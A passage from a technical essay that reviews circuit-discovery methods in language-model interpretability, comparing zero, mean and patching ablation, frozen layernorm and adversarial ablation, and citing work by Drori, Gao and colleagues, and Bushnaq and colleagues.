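The paper concludes that each circuit is one valid version of the mechanism among many. But it counts a circuit as faithful if its accuracy on the task's prompts is at most slightly below the full model's. By that standard, Drori's bad circuits could count as faithful too. A circuit that gets 95% of the opposite-gender prompts right does better than the original model, which gets 89%, whichever rule the circuit follows. The experiment is strong evidence that many circuits can do the task, but much weaker evidence that the original model does it in all those ways.

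The circuits may also have more in common than the 4.1% suggests. Across 20 searches with the penalty, only 11 edges appeared in every circuit, but those 11 alone achieve over 90% accuracy, and three of them achieve 86.7%. When the search couldn't use those three, it found no circuit with more than 80% accuracy on the full set of prompts.

It did find accurate circuits without the three edges after the prompts were split into two templates. The paper presents this as evidence that the core isn't essential. But the correct name always comes first in one template and second in the other, so a circuit for a single template can find the answer by position, without detecting which name appears twice. These circuits could be real alternatives in the model, or shortcuts that work because the prompts are so narrow, as in Drori's experiment.

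The paper also gives a mathematical argument for expecting many circuits. If the edges' effects on the logits roughly add up, there are far more sets of edges than distinguishable outputs, so some very different sets must produce nearly the same output. But the number of distinguishable outputs grows exponentially with the number of prompts. There are about 2^6,400 ways to choose 1,000 of GPT-2's roughly 32,500 edges. If we can distinguish about 1,000 levels of logit difference (roughly 2^10) on each prompt, the argument guarantees a match on at most about 640 prompts, though two circuits could still agree on more.

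### One mechanism behind different circuits

In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, Bayat Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) asked whether circuits with different edges work differently. In their main task, which was copying, the input is five random words, a target word, ten more random words and then the first five again, and the model has to predict the target. They divided the vocabulary into four bands by word frequency in the training data and added a control condition that mixed the bands. Running three searches per condition on each of five Pythia language models produced 75 circuits.

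The circuits differed considerably. In the largest model, circuits from different bands overlapped by only 37% on average. But circuits from the same band overlapped by only 39%, so most of the variation came from repeating the search rather than from the words.

To see whether the differences affected what the circuits do, Bayat Makou and colleagues started with the edges common to all five conditions and added the edges found in only one. The added edges improved accuracy on the other conditions 81% to 97% as much as on the condition they came from. In the four larger models, the edges found in at least three conditions were enough to recover nearly all of the circuits' accuracy. A smaller experiment on subject–verb agreement gave similar results. The researchers conclude that the search finds different versions of one mechanism.

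This conclusion would be weak if the test couldn't detect different mechanisms, so they tried it on a case where the mechanisms were known to differ. They trained small transformers to follow one of two rules, depending on the first token: copy a word from the prompt, or look up the answer in a memorized table. In six of these models, ablation confirmed that the rules used different components. Circuits for the same rule worked almost perfectly on each other's test prompts, while circuits for one rule averaged 58% accuracy on prompts for the other. Edges specific to one rule gave no benefit on the other.

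The same test can be applied to Drori's circuits, with opposite-gender prompts as one condition and same-gender prompts as the other. The bad circuits work on the first and fail almost completely on the second, while the original model does well on both. So the good and bad circuits use different mechanisms, and they aren't equally faithful, because only the good rule agrees with the original model on the same-gender prompts. *All Circuits Lead to Rome* is right that a search can return many high-scoring circuits, as Drori's seeds show, but the seeds also show that some of those circuits can be wrong about the model.

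The difference in methods may explain part of the disagreement. Bayat Makou and colleagues removed edges one at a time and kept those whose removal changed the original model's output too much. Their search therefore aimed to match the model, while Drori's rewarded the correct answer. Bayat Makou and colleagues didn't test learned masks, which they list as future work.

Their conclusion could still apply within each group of Drori's circuits. The circuits that follow the good rule might be different selections from one mechanism in the original model, with a common core of nodes that produces most of the behavior. Drori doesn't report how many nodes the 77 circuits share. A simple test would be to count the nodes that appear in most of the good circuits and then ablate them in the original model.

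## Replacement values and normalization: how test settings change the circuit

The value that replaces each missing node affects every pruned model, whatever the task. So does whether the normalization steps are allowed to adjust to a residual stream that has lost most of its contents. In *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, Drori varied both settings, and each had a large effect on circuit size.

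### Zero or the mean

Drori chose zero ablation over OpenAI's mean ablation, which uses averages from the pretraining data, because zero ablation gave smaller circuits in all but one comparison. In hindsight, he thinks mean ablation may have given more faithful circuits, even though its circuit for matching a pronoun to a name needed about 100 nodes.

A commenter on *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, apparently a member of OpenAI's team, was surprised by the size difference and wrote that "in our experiments we generally found the opposite". The commenter didn't say which models or tasks those experiments used.

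If the comment describes OpenAI's models, Drori's findings are harder to apply to OpenAI's circuits. All his examples of unfaithful circuits come from zero ablation, so they don't show how often mean ablation produces the same failures. But we can't assume that mean ablation prevented those failures in OpenAI's circuits. Drori distrusts zero ablation partly because it made small circuits so easy to find, and mean ablation may have done the same in OpenAI's models.

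Some of the failures could occur under either setting. The two rules for the indirect-object task agree on every opposite-gender prompt, whatever replaces the missing nodes. The pronoun head could also lose its attention pattern under mean ablation. If its query and key nodes are both ablated, every attention score is the mean query times the mean key, so the head still attends equally to all tokens.

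However, a search could recover the pattern more easily with mean ablation than with zero ablation. Suppose the mean query is 2, and the key is 4 on a name and 0 on other words. Turning on the key node alone gives the name a score of 8 and every other word a score of 0. Under zero ablation, the query would be 0, so the same step would leave every score at 0.

It isn't clear why the two teams found opposite size orderings. Both teams' models set three quarters of the activations to zero at many locations, so zero is a fairly natural value in both. Gao and colleagues also chose RMSNorm so that zero would have a special meaning in the residual stream. Drori also limits activations in the stream itself, which may make zero even more typical there. That might explain some of the difference, but nobody has published a test of it.

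### What a replacement value gives the circuit

Disagreements like this also occur in ordinary language models. Miller, Chughtai and Saunders (2024), in *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust*, found that faithfulness scores are highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes in the ablation method. The forum post *Zero and mean ablation disagree about which head drives this* reports opposite answers from the two methods for one feature in one model, and finds no principled reason to prefer the answer from zero ablation.

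The replacement value matters because it determines which information the circuit has to supply itself. Imagine two nodes in a model of children's stories. One has the value 4 whenever a pronoun should come next, which happens at 5% of positions, and 0 otherwise. The other has the value 3 after a female name, −3 after a male name and 0 elsewhere. If we ablate both on a pronoun prompt with a female name, the rest of the model receives these values:

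| Replacement | "A pronoun comes next" | Gender of the name |
|---|---|---|
| None (node left on) | 4 | 3 |
| Zero | 0 | 0 |
| Mean over all stories | 0.2 | About 0 |
| Mean over the task's prompts | 4 | 0 |
| Value on a matching prompt with a male name | 4 | −3 |
| Value from a random place in a story | Usually 0, sometimes 4 | Usually 0, sometimes 3 or −3 |

When the replacement value is zero or the mean over all stories, the circuit has to determine both that a pronoun comes next and which one. The mean over the task's prompts already supplies the first piece of information, so the circuit only has to choose the pronoun. In the forum discussion of *Transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust*, the post's author summarized the point as "The ablation determines the task." A reader replied that "mean ablation" is underspecified until we know which text the mean comes from, and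 that a mean over general web text should behave much like zero. The author agreed.

Gao and colleagues use this point to defend choosing the pretraining mean. The main alternative they considered was activation patching, which here replaces a node's activation with its value on the other prompt in the pair. In the task with sets and strings, both prompts in a pair use the same variable name, but different pairs use different names. A node that carries the name therefore has the same value on both prompts, and patching it changes nothing. The search can drop every node that copies the name to the end of the prompt, even though the model needs the name to find the variable's type. Mean ablation removes the name, so the circuit has to include those nodes. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found it much easier to get good scores with patching, but the resulting circuits were "qualitatively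 unsatisfying".

That is a good reason to prefer the pretraining mean to a paired prompt. It shows that using the mean requires a more complete circuit, but it doesn't show that the search will complete the circuit with the nodes the original model uses.

### Does leaving the normal range help or hurt?

In an appendix on validating circuits, Gao and colleagues answer three objections to mean ablation, which they take from the researchers who developed causal scrubbing:

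- **It can push the model into states that never occur on real text.** Gao and colleagues reply that this matters only if the circuit depends on the nodes outside it. Even then, abnormal activations "should harm performance much more often than it helps".
- **It can have unpredictable effects on the measured performance.** They expect these effects to make the scores noisier and the circuits look worse on average, so the method is unlikely to make a model look more interpretable than it is.
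- **It removes variation that the model might rely on.** They accept that this could be a problem. To make it less likely, they also ablate the circuit from the whole model and check that performance collapses.

The first two replies are convincing for a circuit chosen before the test. If a researcher draws a circuit by hand and then ablates everything else, any accidental effect will probably worsen the circuit's performance. But the mask search looks for the combination of nodes with the lowest loss under mean ablation. If abnormal activations lower the loss for even a small share of combinations, the search will favour those combinations.

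For example, suppose the accidental effect of an ablation on the task loss is normally distributed, with a mean increase of 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. A random ablation then lowers the loss only about 2% of the time. But the best of 256 independent draws will typically be about 2.8 standard deviations better than average, which lowers the loss by 0.4. Gradient descent finds such exceptions much more efficiently than random sampling does.

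Such an exception can arise in a single neuron. Suppose a neuron receives +1 after female names and −1 after male names, and a node outside the circuit adds −5 on every task prompt. The neuron outputs 0 when its input is negative, so in the original model it outputs 0 after every name. If zero ablation removes the −5, the neuron outputs 1 after female names and 0 after male names, so it now detects gender, which it did not do in the original model. Mean ablation keeps the neuron's output at 0 if the outside node averages −5 over the pretraining text, but creates the same gender detector if the node averages 0 over that text.

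Drori's nonsense task shows that this worry is real in practice, at least for zero ablation. Switching off most of the network let the model complete sentences it had never learned to complete. Nobody has reported a nonsense task with mean ablation, which would be the obvious way to test how far Gao and colleagues' argument holds when a search chooses the mask.

Their third reply is less vulnerable to this problem because its evidence, the collapse after removing the circuit, isn't something the search optimized for. The search rewards a mask when the model performs well with everything outside the circuit turned off, but not when the model performs badly with the circuit turned off. But a shortcut circuit can pass the removal test too, as the made-up latest-noun circuit did.

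Li and Janson give the search even more freedom by letting it adjust the constant that replaces each missing component to minimize the loss. They report that this leads to smaller circuits with lower losses than earlier ablation methods. The constants are the same on every prompt, so they can't carry information about a particular one, but they can turn on a neuron like the one above. A lower loss could therefore mean either that the constants interfere less with a real circuit or that they help build a new one.

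A simple precaution would be to search for a circuit with one kind of ablation and test it with another. If a circuit found with mean ablation works only when its missing nodes are set exactly to their means, its low task loss is weak evidence of how the original model works.

### Causal scrubbing

Causal scrubbing is a demanding version of this test. As Gao and colleagues describe it, it has two conditions:

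1. If an explanation treats two values of a node as having the same meaning, swapping one for the other must not hurt performance.
2. If an explanation treats a node as irrelevant, replacing its activation with any value it takes on the pretraining text must not hurt performance.

OpenAI's circuits don't fully meet either condition. On the first, the earlier check that limited every node to two values succeeded on only some tasks. Wider models with the same number of nonzero weights generally did better. For a model of a given size, keeping more nonzero weights made the two-value version work better but also made the circuits larger, so smaller circuits don't necessarily have simpler nodes.

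A node can fail the two-value test and still be understandable. One node in the bracket circuit has three values, for positions outside a list, inside a flat list and inside a nested one. Some key channels grow steadily through the text, so the head attends more to recent tokens. Describing these nodes as on or off is too crude, but that doesn't make the circuit a shortcut.

Mean ablation is a weaker version of the second condition, because it tests one typical value instead of every value the node takes. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues found the full condition much harder to satisfy. They argue that the loss of faithfulness from using the mean is "not so bad", but say that full confidence in their circuits will ultimately require some form of causal scrubbing.

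Random values disrupt a circuit more than mean values do, partly because their noise accumulates. Suppose 100 missing nodes feed one signal, and each varies independently around its mean with a standard deviation of about 0.1. Mean ablation adds no variation, while random values add noise with a standard deviation of about 1. If the correct signal has a strength of 2, the noise reverses it about 2% of the time. With 1,000 missing nodes, the standard deviation rises to about 3.2, and the noise reverses the signal about 26% of the time. This effect should be smaller in weight-sparse models because each node has few inputs, but many small contributions can still add up in the residual stream.

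In the original model, those contributions might be harmless because they cancel. For example, two irrelevant nodes might always have opposite values, +3 and −3 on some texts and −3 and +3 on others, so their sum is always zero. If we draw each node's value from a different text, the sum is sometimes +6 or −6, which never happens in the original model. A perfectly faithful circuit could fail the test for that reason.

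Drori writes that ideas like causal scrubbing "seem on the right track but possibly too strict". He doesn't explain why, but broken cancellations are one plausible reason. A milder version would take all the missing nodes' values from a single text, which keeps the sum at zero. But that text might supply useful information along with the noise, as paired prompts do with the variable name. Using many unrelated donor texts and measuring how often the circuit fails would help, rather than requiring it to work under every replacement.

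Drori suggests settling on a good measure of faithfulness, changing the pruning method to satisfy it, and then checking again whether weight-sparse models have smaller circuits than dense ones. The last step is important because OpenAI got its factor of 16 by comparing circuits found with mean ablation. A stricter condition would probably make the circuits in both kinds of model larger, and we don't know whether the ratio would stay the same.

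### A refusal circuit that reverses

Seth, Gosalia and colleagues (2026), in *Circuit Discovery, Evaluation, and Application Toolkit for Mechanistic Interpretability*, give an example of a circuit whose score depends on the ablation. They present CircuitKIT, a software library for finding and testing circuits, and use it to look for the parts of a small chat model, Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, that refuse harmful requests. They pair harmful requests with benign ones and measure refusal as the logit of "No" minus the logit of "Yes".

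Unlike Drori's circuits, this one comes from a dense model, consists of whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and isn't small. It keeps 256 of the model's 364 components. Seth and colleagues test it on harmful requests in two ways and score it with

(circuit on harmful requests − full model on benign requests) / (full model on harmful requests − full model on benign requests).

A score of 1 means the circuit refuses harmful requests as strongly as the full model does, and 0 means it refuses them only as strongly as the full model refuses benign ones.

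| What happens to everything outside the circuit | Score |
|---|---|
| It takes the values it has on the matching benign request | 0.85 |
| It becomes zero | −2.61 |

Under patching, the circuit recovers 85% of the gap between harmful and benign requests. Under zero ablation, its logit for "Yes" is 1.55 higher than its logit for "No", a margin far below the full model's on benign requests. The same components seem to produce either refusal or compliance depending on the test.

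The way the circuit was selected probably explains some of this. The search method, EAP-IG, ranks connections by the estimated effect of replacing their activations with those from the benign request, which is very similar to the patching test. The circuit did well on that test but badly on one that used a kind of replacement the search had not used.

Patching also preserves anything that harmful and benign requests share. For example, both might contain a signal that the model should answer a yes-or-no question. If 20 of the 108 missing components carry that signal, patching keeps it and zero ablation deletes it. The circuit could then be a real part of how the model refuses but still depend on components outside it.

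The negative score compares the ablated circuit on harmful requests with the full model on benign ones, so it doesn't show whether the circuit still distinguishes the two kinds of request. If the ablated circuit scored −3 on benign requests, it would still favour "No" more strongly on harmful ones, and zero ablation would only have shifted all its answers towards "Yes". If it also scored −1.55 on benign requests, it would have lost the distinction. Seth and colleagues don't report the ablated circuit's score on benign requests, and they used only one random seed for this experiment.

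The two tests often disagree elsewhere. Seth and colleagues found circuits for the indirect-object task in six language models. The circuits scored between 0.91 and 1.00 under patching, but between 0.24 and 1.00 under zero ablation. In GPT-2 small, neither score reliably showed whether a method had found the attention heads that Wang and colleagues identified by hand. Of the six search methods, the one that found the most of those heads scored 1.00 under patching but only 0.22 under zero ablation. Another scored 0.89 under patching and 1.00 under zero ablation, but none of its top 15 components were among those heads.

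This means a claim such as "the circuit recovers 85% of the behaviour" is incomplete without the replacement value, and a circuit deserves more confidence if it works with several replacement values. We can't tell from this evidence which ablation to trust.

### How normalization amplifies a weak signal

Besides the replacement value, a pruned model can get help from layernorm, which magnifies whatever remains once pruning has shrunk the residual stream.

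Suppose the stream in the original model has size 10, and a component of size 1 points towards the right answer. Normalization divides that component by the stream's size, giving 1/10 = 0.1. Now suppose the pruned model keeps half of the helpful component but almost nothing else, so the stream has size 1. Normalization then gives 0.5/1 = 0.5. The helpful component is half as large as in the original model before normalization, but its effect on the logits is five times as large.

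Freezing layernorm removes this advantage. Drori runs the original model on each batch of prompts, records the number that each normalization step divides by, and uses the same numbers in the pruned model. In the example, the pruned model's 0.5 would be divided by 10, giving 0.05. If the logit difference between the right and wrong answers is 30 times the normalized component, the results are:

| Model | Helpful component | Divided by | Logit difference | Probability of the right answer |
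|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1 | 10 | 3 | 95% |
| Pruned | 0.5 | 1 | 15 | Over 99.9% |
| Pruned, frozen layernorm | 0.5 | 10 | 1.5 | 82% |

The effect on circuit size can be large. Suppose 20 nodes in the original model each contribute 0.05 to the helpful component. A task loss of 0.15 requires a logit difference of about 1.8. With frozen layernorm, a circuit needs 13 of the 20 nodes to reach that difference. Without freezing, it needs only 2, as long as the stream stays at size 1. Both nodes in the smaller circuit would be real contributors to the answer, but the circuit would falsely imply that the original model relies on just those two.

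Drori's measurements fit this explanation. The stream entering the final normalization step is smaller in the pruned model than in the original. When he froze layernorm, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same task loss.

Amplification might also explain why zero ablation gave Drori smaller circuits than mean ablation. Suppose a channel has a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 4, so its typical size is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Zero ablation reduces that size to 0, mean ablation leaves 3, and resample ablation leaves about 5. Zero ablation therefore allows the most amplification and resample ablation allows hardly any. We could test this by repeating Drori's comparison with frozen layernorm. If amplification is the main cause, the difference in circuit size should mostly disappear. Amplification can't be the only factor, though, because OpenAI's models also normalize the stream, and the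 commenter reported that mean ablation gave smaller circuits in those models.

OpenAI's rescaling of the final logits can have a similar effect, because multiplying the logits by five is the same as dividing the final stream by a number one fifth as large. Anyone who freezes layernorm to prevent amplification should therefore leave out this scale or report it, since it can restore much of that amplification.

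### Freezing doesn't reliably fix the circuits

If amplification were the main cause of unfaithful circuits, freezing layernorm should produce better ones. Drori tested this by repeating his indirect-object experiment, in which a circuit can follow the first name (the good rule) or do the opposite of the second name (the bad rule). On same-gender prompts, circuits found with frozen layernorm did better than the standard circuits in the model with 3,072 channels but, to his surprise, worse in the model with 1,024 channels.

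The result for the larger model makes sense given the previous section's rough estimate that, in the original model, the first name contributes about 1.77 to the logit difference and the second about 0.32. A circuit that follows the good rule can almost reach the required 1.8 with no amplification, while one that follows the bad rule has to multiply its signal by nearly six. Freezing makes this amplification much harder, although the search can still strengthen the second name's signal by leaving out nodes that oppose it.

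This explanation doesn't imply that freezing would help in other models. Freezing limits how much a circuit can amplify a signal, but it doesn't favour the first name over the second. If the second name has more influence in the 1,024-channel model, the bad rule might not need much amplification. Drori doesn't report that model's accuracy on each kind of prompt, so we can't make the same estimate for it.

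Freezing could also leak information to the pruned model, because the recorded numbers come from the original model and can differ from prompt to prompt. Suppose the stream has size 10 after male names and 8 after female names. A node's constant output of 1 would become 0.1 in the first case and 0.125 in the second. Multiplied by 30, that is a difference of 0.75 logits between male and female names, even though the node doesn't respond to names. It isn't known whether Drori's circuits rely on this, but using one average number for all prompts would prevent it.

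The two models' opposite results could also come from the search settings. Each model's 100 runs shared one set of settings, which may happen to generalize well for one model and badly for the other. With only two models that disagree, we can't say whether freezing makes circuits more faithful on average.

Drori still considers it "morally correct" to freeze layernorm, because otherwise the pruned model can amplify its signal in a way the original never does. That seems right to me for measuring circuit size, even if it doesn't prevent shortcuts. The commenter who questioned the size ordering also found the layernorm results surprising and wondered what would happen in models trained without layernorm. Such a model would have nothing to freeze, and a circuit would have to reach the right logits with its nodes' actual contributions.

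## Adversarial ablation: removing the most damaging subset

Freezing layernorm limits how far a pruned model can amplify a weak signal, but the model can also get the right answer because the mask removed nodes whose large effects cancel. A commenter on *weight sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful* raised this problem, writing as a member of the team behind parameter decomposition, which splits a network's weights into simple parts. The suggested remedy is to have an optimizer, the adversary, choose the subset of nodes outside the circuit whose removal does the most damage, rather than removing all of them at once.

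### Omissions that cancel

Suppose a circuit has one node, which adds 0.5 to the correct answer's margin, or logit difference. Two nodes outside the circuit add +6 and −5. There are four ways to treat them:

| Nodes outside the circuit | Margin | Probability of the correct answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both on (original model) | 1.5 | 82% |
| Both ablated (the usual test) | 0.5 | 62% |
| Only the −5 node ablated | 6.5 | 99.8% |
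| Only the +6 node ablated | −4.5 | 1% |

The correct answer stays ahead in the first two rows, so the usual test suggests that the nodes omitted from the circuit hardly matter. Only the last row shows that some of them do.

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq, Braun et al., 2026), a technical report from the interpretability company Goodfire, turns this into a general rule. If a model still works when two parts are removed together but fails when either is removed alone, both parts are important. A circuit therefore accounts for an output only if every set of parts that contains the circuit produces that output. With n nodes outside the circuit there are 2ⁿ such sets, and the usual test covers only one of them.

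### How the adversary chooses

Nobody can try 2ⁿ sets when n is in the thousands, so the adversary uses gradient ascent, which is the mask search's method run in the opposite direction:

1. Fix the circuit. Its nodes stay on throughout.
2. Give every other node a number r between 0 and 1. At 1 the node works normally, at 0 its replacement value takes over, and in between it gets a mixture of the two.
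3. Run the model on a batch of prompts, with the same r values for every prompt, and compute the loss.
4. Move each r a small step in the direction that raises the loss, without letting it leave the range from 0 to 1.
5. Repeat the last two steps a set number of times. The final loss is the circuit's score.

In the example, the margin is 0.5 + 6r₁ − 5r₂. If r₁ and r₂ both start at 0.5, the margin starts at 1. Lowering r₁ and raising r₂ both increase the loss, so the adversary ends at r₁ = 0 and r₂ = 1, where the margin is −4.5.

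This procedure can test a finished circuit or be part of the search for one. In a search, one optimizer changes the circuit to lower the loss while the adversary changes the r values to raise it. The commenter says layernorm then doesn't need to be frozen, presumably because the adversary can leave enough of the residual stream in place to undo the amplification.

A high loss proves that a damaging subset exists, because the adversary has found one, but a low loss doesn't rule one out, because gradient ascent may have failed to find it.

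### Random subsets are easier to survive

Stochastic ablation, an alternative that takes less compute, sets the r values at random. In the example above, switching each outside node on or off by a coin toss would produce the damaging case a quarter of the time. But random choices work poorly when the damage depends on many nodes at once.

Suppose a circuit contributes a margin of 3, and 40 nodes lie outside it. Twenty of them add 0.5 each and the other twenty subtract 0.5 each. The margin is 3 whether all 40 are on or all are off. If a coin toss decides whether each one stays on, the margin averages 3 with a standard deviation of about 1.6, so the model gets the answer wrong only about 3% of the time. The adversary removes just the twenty helpful nodes, which lowers the margin to −7.

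The parameter decomposition team switched from random to adversarial ablation for this reason. Its second method, Stochastic Parameter Decomposition (2025), used random partial ablations and worked on small artificial models. But when Bushnaq and colleagues trained a decomposition of a language model without an adversary, they could still find ablations of supposedly unimportant parts that made the decomposition's match to the original model worse than random.

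### How an adversary can break a faithful circuit

An unrestricted adversary can also make a good circuit fail. A network may contain many mechanisms that it isn't using on a given prompt, and each can add a little interference to the output. This interference normally cancels because the mechanisms are unrelated to one another. An adversary can prevent the cancellation by removing only the mechanisms whose interference happens to help, so that the harmful interference adds up.

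For example, suppose a faithful circuit has a margin of 3, and 1,000 unused nodes each raise or lower that margin by 0.01 at random on each prompt. Together they usually change it by about 0.3. But on a single prompt, the adversary can remove the 500 or so nodes that raise the margin. The rest lower it by about 5, so the circuit gets the answer wrong.

This is why the r values have to stay the same across a batch. A node that hurts on one prompt helps on another, so with 100 prompts the best single choice of r values lowers the average margin by only about 0.4. The rule doesn't protect the circuit in the first example, because the −5 node there hurts on every prompt.

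Bushnaq and colleagues justify the rule by considering how people would use a decomposition. Someone might remove the parts of a model that store its knowledge of biology and expect the rest to work as before. That choice of parts is very unlikely to match the random interference on some unrelated text. If it did, removing them would spoil the output on that text and few others.

### Decomposing weights

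Bushnaq and colleagues applied their method, adVersarial Parameter Decomposition (VPD), to an ordinary dense language model. The model has four layers and about 67 million parameters, and was trained on the Pile, a large collection of text. They left its token embeddings alone and decomposed the other 28 million or so parameters, which form 24 weight matrices.

VPD writes each matrix W as a sum of simple matrices, or subcomponents:

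W ≈ u₁v₁ᵀ + u₂v₂ᵀ + …

Each subcomponent measures how far the input points in one direction, v, and writes a proportional amount in another direction, u. These directions can involve many neurons or several attention heads, so a subcomponent is a different kind of unit from a node in a weight-sparse model. The method used about 10,000 of the 38,912 available subcomponents. On average, 205 of them matter at any one token.

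A separate network decides which ones matter. For every subcomponent at every token, it predicts an importance g between 0 and 1. The subcomponent then runs at strength

m = g + (1 − g)r,

where r comes from the adversary or from a random draw. If g is 1, the subcomponent always runs at full strength. If g is 0, it can run at any strength from 0 to 1, and the model's output should hardly change.

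Training gives equal weight to matching the original model's output under random r values and under the adversary's. Further terms keep the number of important subcomponents low and make the subcomponents add up to the original weights. On each batch, the adversary updates its r values three times to worsen the match, while training updates the decomposition to improve it. The adversary carries its r values over from one batch to the next, which saves computation. For evaluation, it starts afresh on each batch, uses one set of r values for all the texts, and takes more steps.

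Bushnaq and colleagues note that scaling weights avoids having to choose a replacement activation. However, setting a subcomponent's weights to zero has the same effect as setting its own activation, vᵀx for an input x, to zero, so in that sense VPD still uses zero ablation.

The decomposition withstands a weak adversary but not a strong one:

| Adversary's steps | KL divergence from the original model |
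|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
| 160 | 25.3 |
| 320 | 40.2 |

For comparison, a model that gave each of the 50,277 vocabulary tokens the same probability would have a KL divergence of at most 10.8. After 160 steps, the ablated model is therefore confidently wrong, even though the adversary has altered only subcomponents that VPD classifies as at least partly dispensable. A claim that a circuit survives adversarial ablation therefore needs to include the number of steps.

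### Six subcomponents or 150

Bushnaq and colleagues then looked for circuits behind single predictions. In "The princess lost her crown", the original model gives "her" a probability of 0.586 after "lost". They froze all the subcomponents and learned new importance values for this prediction alone. They did this twice, once with random and adversarial ablation and once with everything outside the circuit removed.

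They had wondered whether the adversary was still necessary at this stage, since the search could only select among fixed parts and had much less room to invent something. The same argument might reassure us about masks on weight-sparse models. But the search without an adversary returned 6 subcomponents, while the search with one returned 150. *Interpreting Language Model Parameters* gives the probability of "her" for both circuits under each kind of test:

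| Treatment of everything outside the circuit | 6 subcomponents | 150 subcomponents |
|---|---|---|
| Removed completely | 0.895 | 1.000 |
| Set to random strengths | 0.969 | 0.999 |
| Set by the adversary | Below 0.0005 | 0.443 |

Only adversarial ablation reveals a problem with the small circuit, which otherwise looks convincing. Four of its subcomponents carry the femaleness of "princess" to the next word, and two respond to "lost" and favour a pronoun. The circuit passes the usual test and the random test, and it also predicts "her" after a new prompt, "The lady lost".

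Two other predictions gave similar results. For "his" in "The prince lost his crown", the circuits had 6 and 160 subcomponents. For the closing bracket in "< u , v >", they had 14 and 158.

Near-perfect predictions don't distinguish the good circuits from the bad ones here. Bushnaq and colleagues treat them as a further sign that the small circuits are unfaithful, because the original model is much less certain. But the 150-subcomponent circuit exceeds the original's certainty by even more, predicting "her" with a probability of 1.000 when everything else is off.

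The bracket task provides better evidence because it includes a comparison with the original model. When the researchers removed the attention outputs in layer 1, which help carry information about the opening bracket, the original model's probability of ">" fell from 0.547 to 0.015. They then removed the same outputs from the 158-subcomponent circuit. The probability stayed at about 1.000 under complete ablation, with everything outside the circuit off, but fell to 0.021 under adversarial ablation, with the adversary controlling the parts outside the circuit. In this case, only adversarial ablation correctly showed that the original model needs these outputs.

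Still, 150 may overstate the size of the mechanism. Each of these circuits explains a single prompt, so the adversary couldn't share its choices across a batch. Bushnaq and colleagues let it control only the subcomponents that VPD had marked as active on the prompt, and set the rest at random. The adversary still controls hundreds of subcomponents, and some of the damage could come from interference specific to one sentence.

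Some of the extra subcomponents may also do little more than keep activations at their usual size. This is apparently why removing one attention output in layer 3 of the bracket circuit ruins the prediction, while removing all the layer's other attention outputs lowers the probability only from 0.547 to 0.498. Drori suspected that many of the important nodes missing from his own circuits also served mainly to keep activations at their usual size.

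### How far the doubt extends

Bushnaq and colleagues think the problem affects any method that selects parts with a mask and doesn't use an adversary. They say this covers "a large fraction of the neural network subgraph identification literature to date". Gao and colleagues' mask search is such a method.

The reasoning is general, but the evidence comes from a handful of predictions by one small model, using parts that VPD produced. Bushnaq and colleagues call it "very unlikely" that earlier learned masks would survive, but they didn't run their adversary on circuits from other methods. The task for the masks in their comparison was also easier than for Gao and colleagues' masks, which have to work for many prompts with opposite answers. The commenter suspected a similar problem in recent work on circuits of neurons, but hadn't checked.

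A circuit that fails this test can still be partly correct. The six subcomponents for "her" correspond almost exactly to the strongest pathways in the larger circuit, and removing one of them from the original model changes its top prediction to "his". The small circuit therefore contains the right parts but omits others that matter. A shortcut circuit would be a more serious error, but the adversary's score alone isn't enough to distinguish it from an incomplete one.

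The made-up subject–verb example shows the difficulty. On "The parents", the subject nodes and the latest-noun nodes each add 4 to the margin for "are", and a third group subtracts 4. An adversary would detect the latest-noun shortcut without longer prompts by ablating the subject nodes and leaving the third group on, which would reduce the margin to 4 − 4 = 0.

But it would reject the subject nodes too. With the latest-noun nodes ablated and the third group still on, the subject nodes' margin is also 4 − 4 = 0. A circuit would need both the subject nodes and the latest-noun nodes to pass, even though the latest-noun nodes contribute nothing to the model's rule once the third group cancels them.

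One solution is to let the adversary switch the latest-noun nodes and the third group only as a unit. The subject nodes would then keep a margin of 4 whether that unit is on or off. Bushnaq and colleagues recognise that an adversary is stricter when it can control related parts separately than when it must treat them as a group. They group subcomponents only after training, so their adversary doesn't use the groups.

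They have no fully satisfying answer to how much robustness a circuit needs. They suggest asking which ablations someone might want to perform, and on which inputs, and requiring the circuit to keep working under those. This is sensible for editing a model, but less helpful for deciding whether a circuit describes the model's method, because the answer then depends on what the researcher plans to do with it.

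### Adversarial tests of weight-sparse circuits

Drori doesn't report an adversarial test of his circuits, and Bushnaq and colleagues report results only for dense models. One of those is a two-layer model trained on SimpleStories, the dataset Drori also uses, so the two setups already overlap. We can estimate how some of Drori's circuits would do on such a test.

The nonsense circuit, which completes sentences with "is" or "when", would fail this test because the adversary can ablate nothing, and the original model doesn't predict those words. No circuit can have a lower worst-case loss than the original model's loss, so a search with a strong enough adversary can't produce a circuit with an ability that the model lacks. The target loss also has to allow for the original model's mistakes. Measuring the distance from the original model's output instead, as VPD does in training, would avoid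 that problem.

The indirect-object circuits that follow the bad rule, which relies on the second name, might fail even on the opposite-gender prompts that produced them. By the earlier rough estimate, the first name contributes 1.77 to the correct pronoun's margin in the original model, and the second name contributes 0.32. The adversary could ablate the first name's contribution and leave the rest of the network on. Layernorm would then no longer amplify the second name's signal, and the bad circuit's probability of the correct pronoun would drop to about 58%. A circuit that follows the first name would keep about 85% if the adversary removed the second name's contribution instead. Other nodes could lower both figures, but the good rule starts with a large advantage.

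For the pronoun head with uniform attention, the result would depend on what its value nodes do in the original model. If they respond only to names, ablating the queries and keys weakens the signal but doesn't change its direction. If they also respond to words like "beach", the adversary can ablate the queries and keys, leave the responses to those words intact, and reverse the answer. The test would help settle whether the missing attention pattern matters.

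Searching with an adversary from the start would be more informative than testing finished circuits, because it would show how large a robust circuit has to be. The circuit for "her" grew 25-fold. If Drori's ten-node pronoun circuit grew as much, it would have 250 nodes, too many to take in at a glance. Weight-sparse models may do better, since each node has few connections through which interference can arrive. Running the same search on a dense model of similar ability would show how much of the weight-sparse models' advantage in circuit size remains.

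## Checks against known programs and single weights

In the tests so far, we have had to infer the original model's method from its behaviour, because training doesn't produce a description of it. Some small networks are instead compiled from a program, so we know the correct circuit and can compare it with the one a search finds. In trained models, ablating a single weight leaves the rest of the network running, so there is no mask that could create a new method.

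### Transformers compiled from programs

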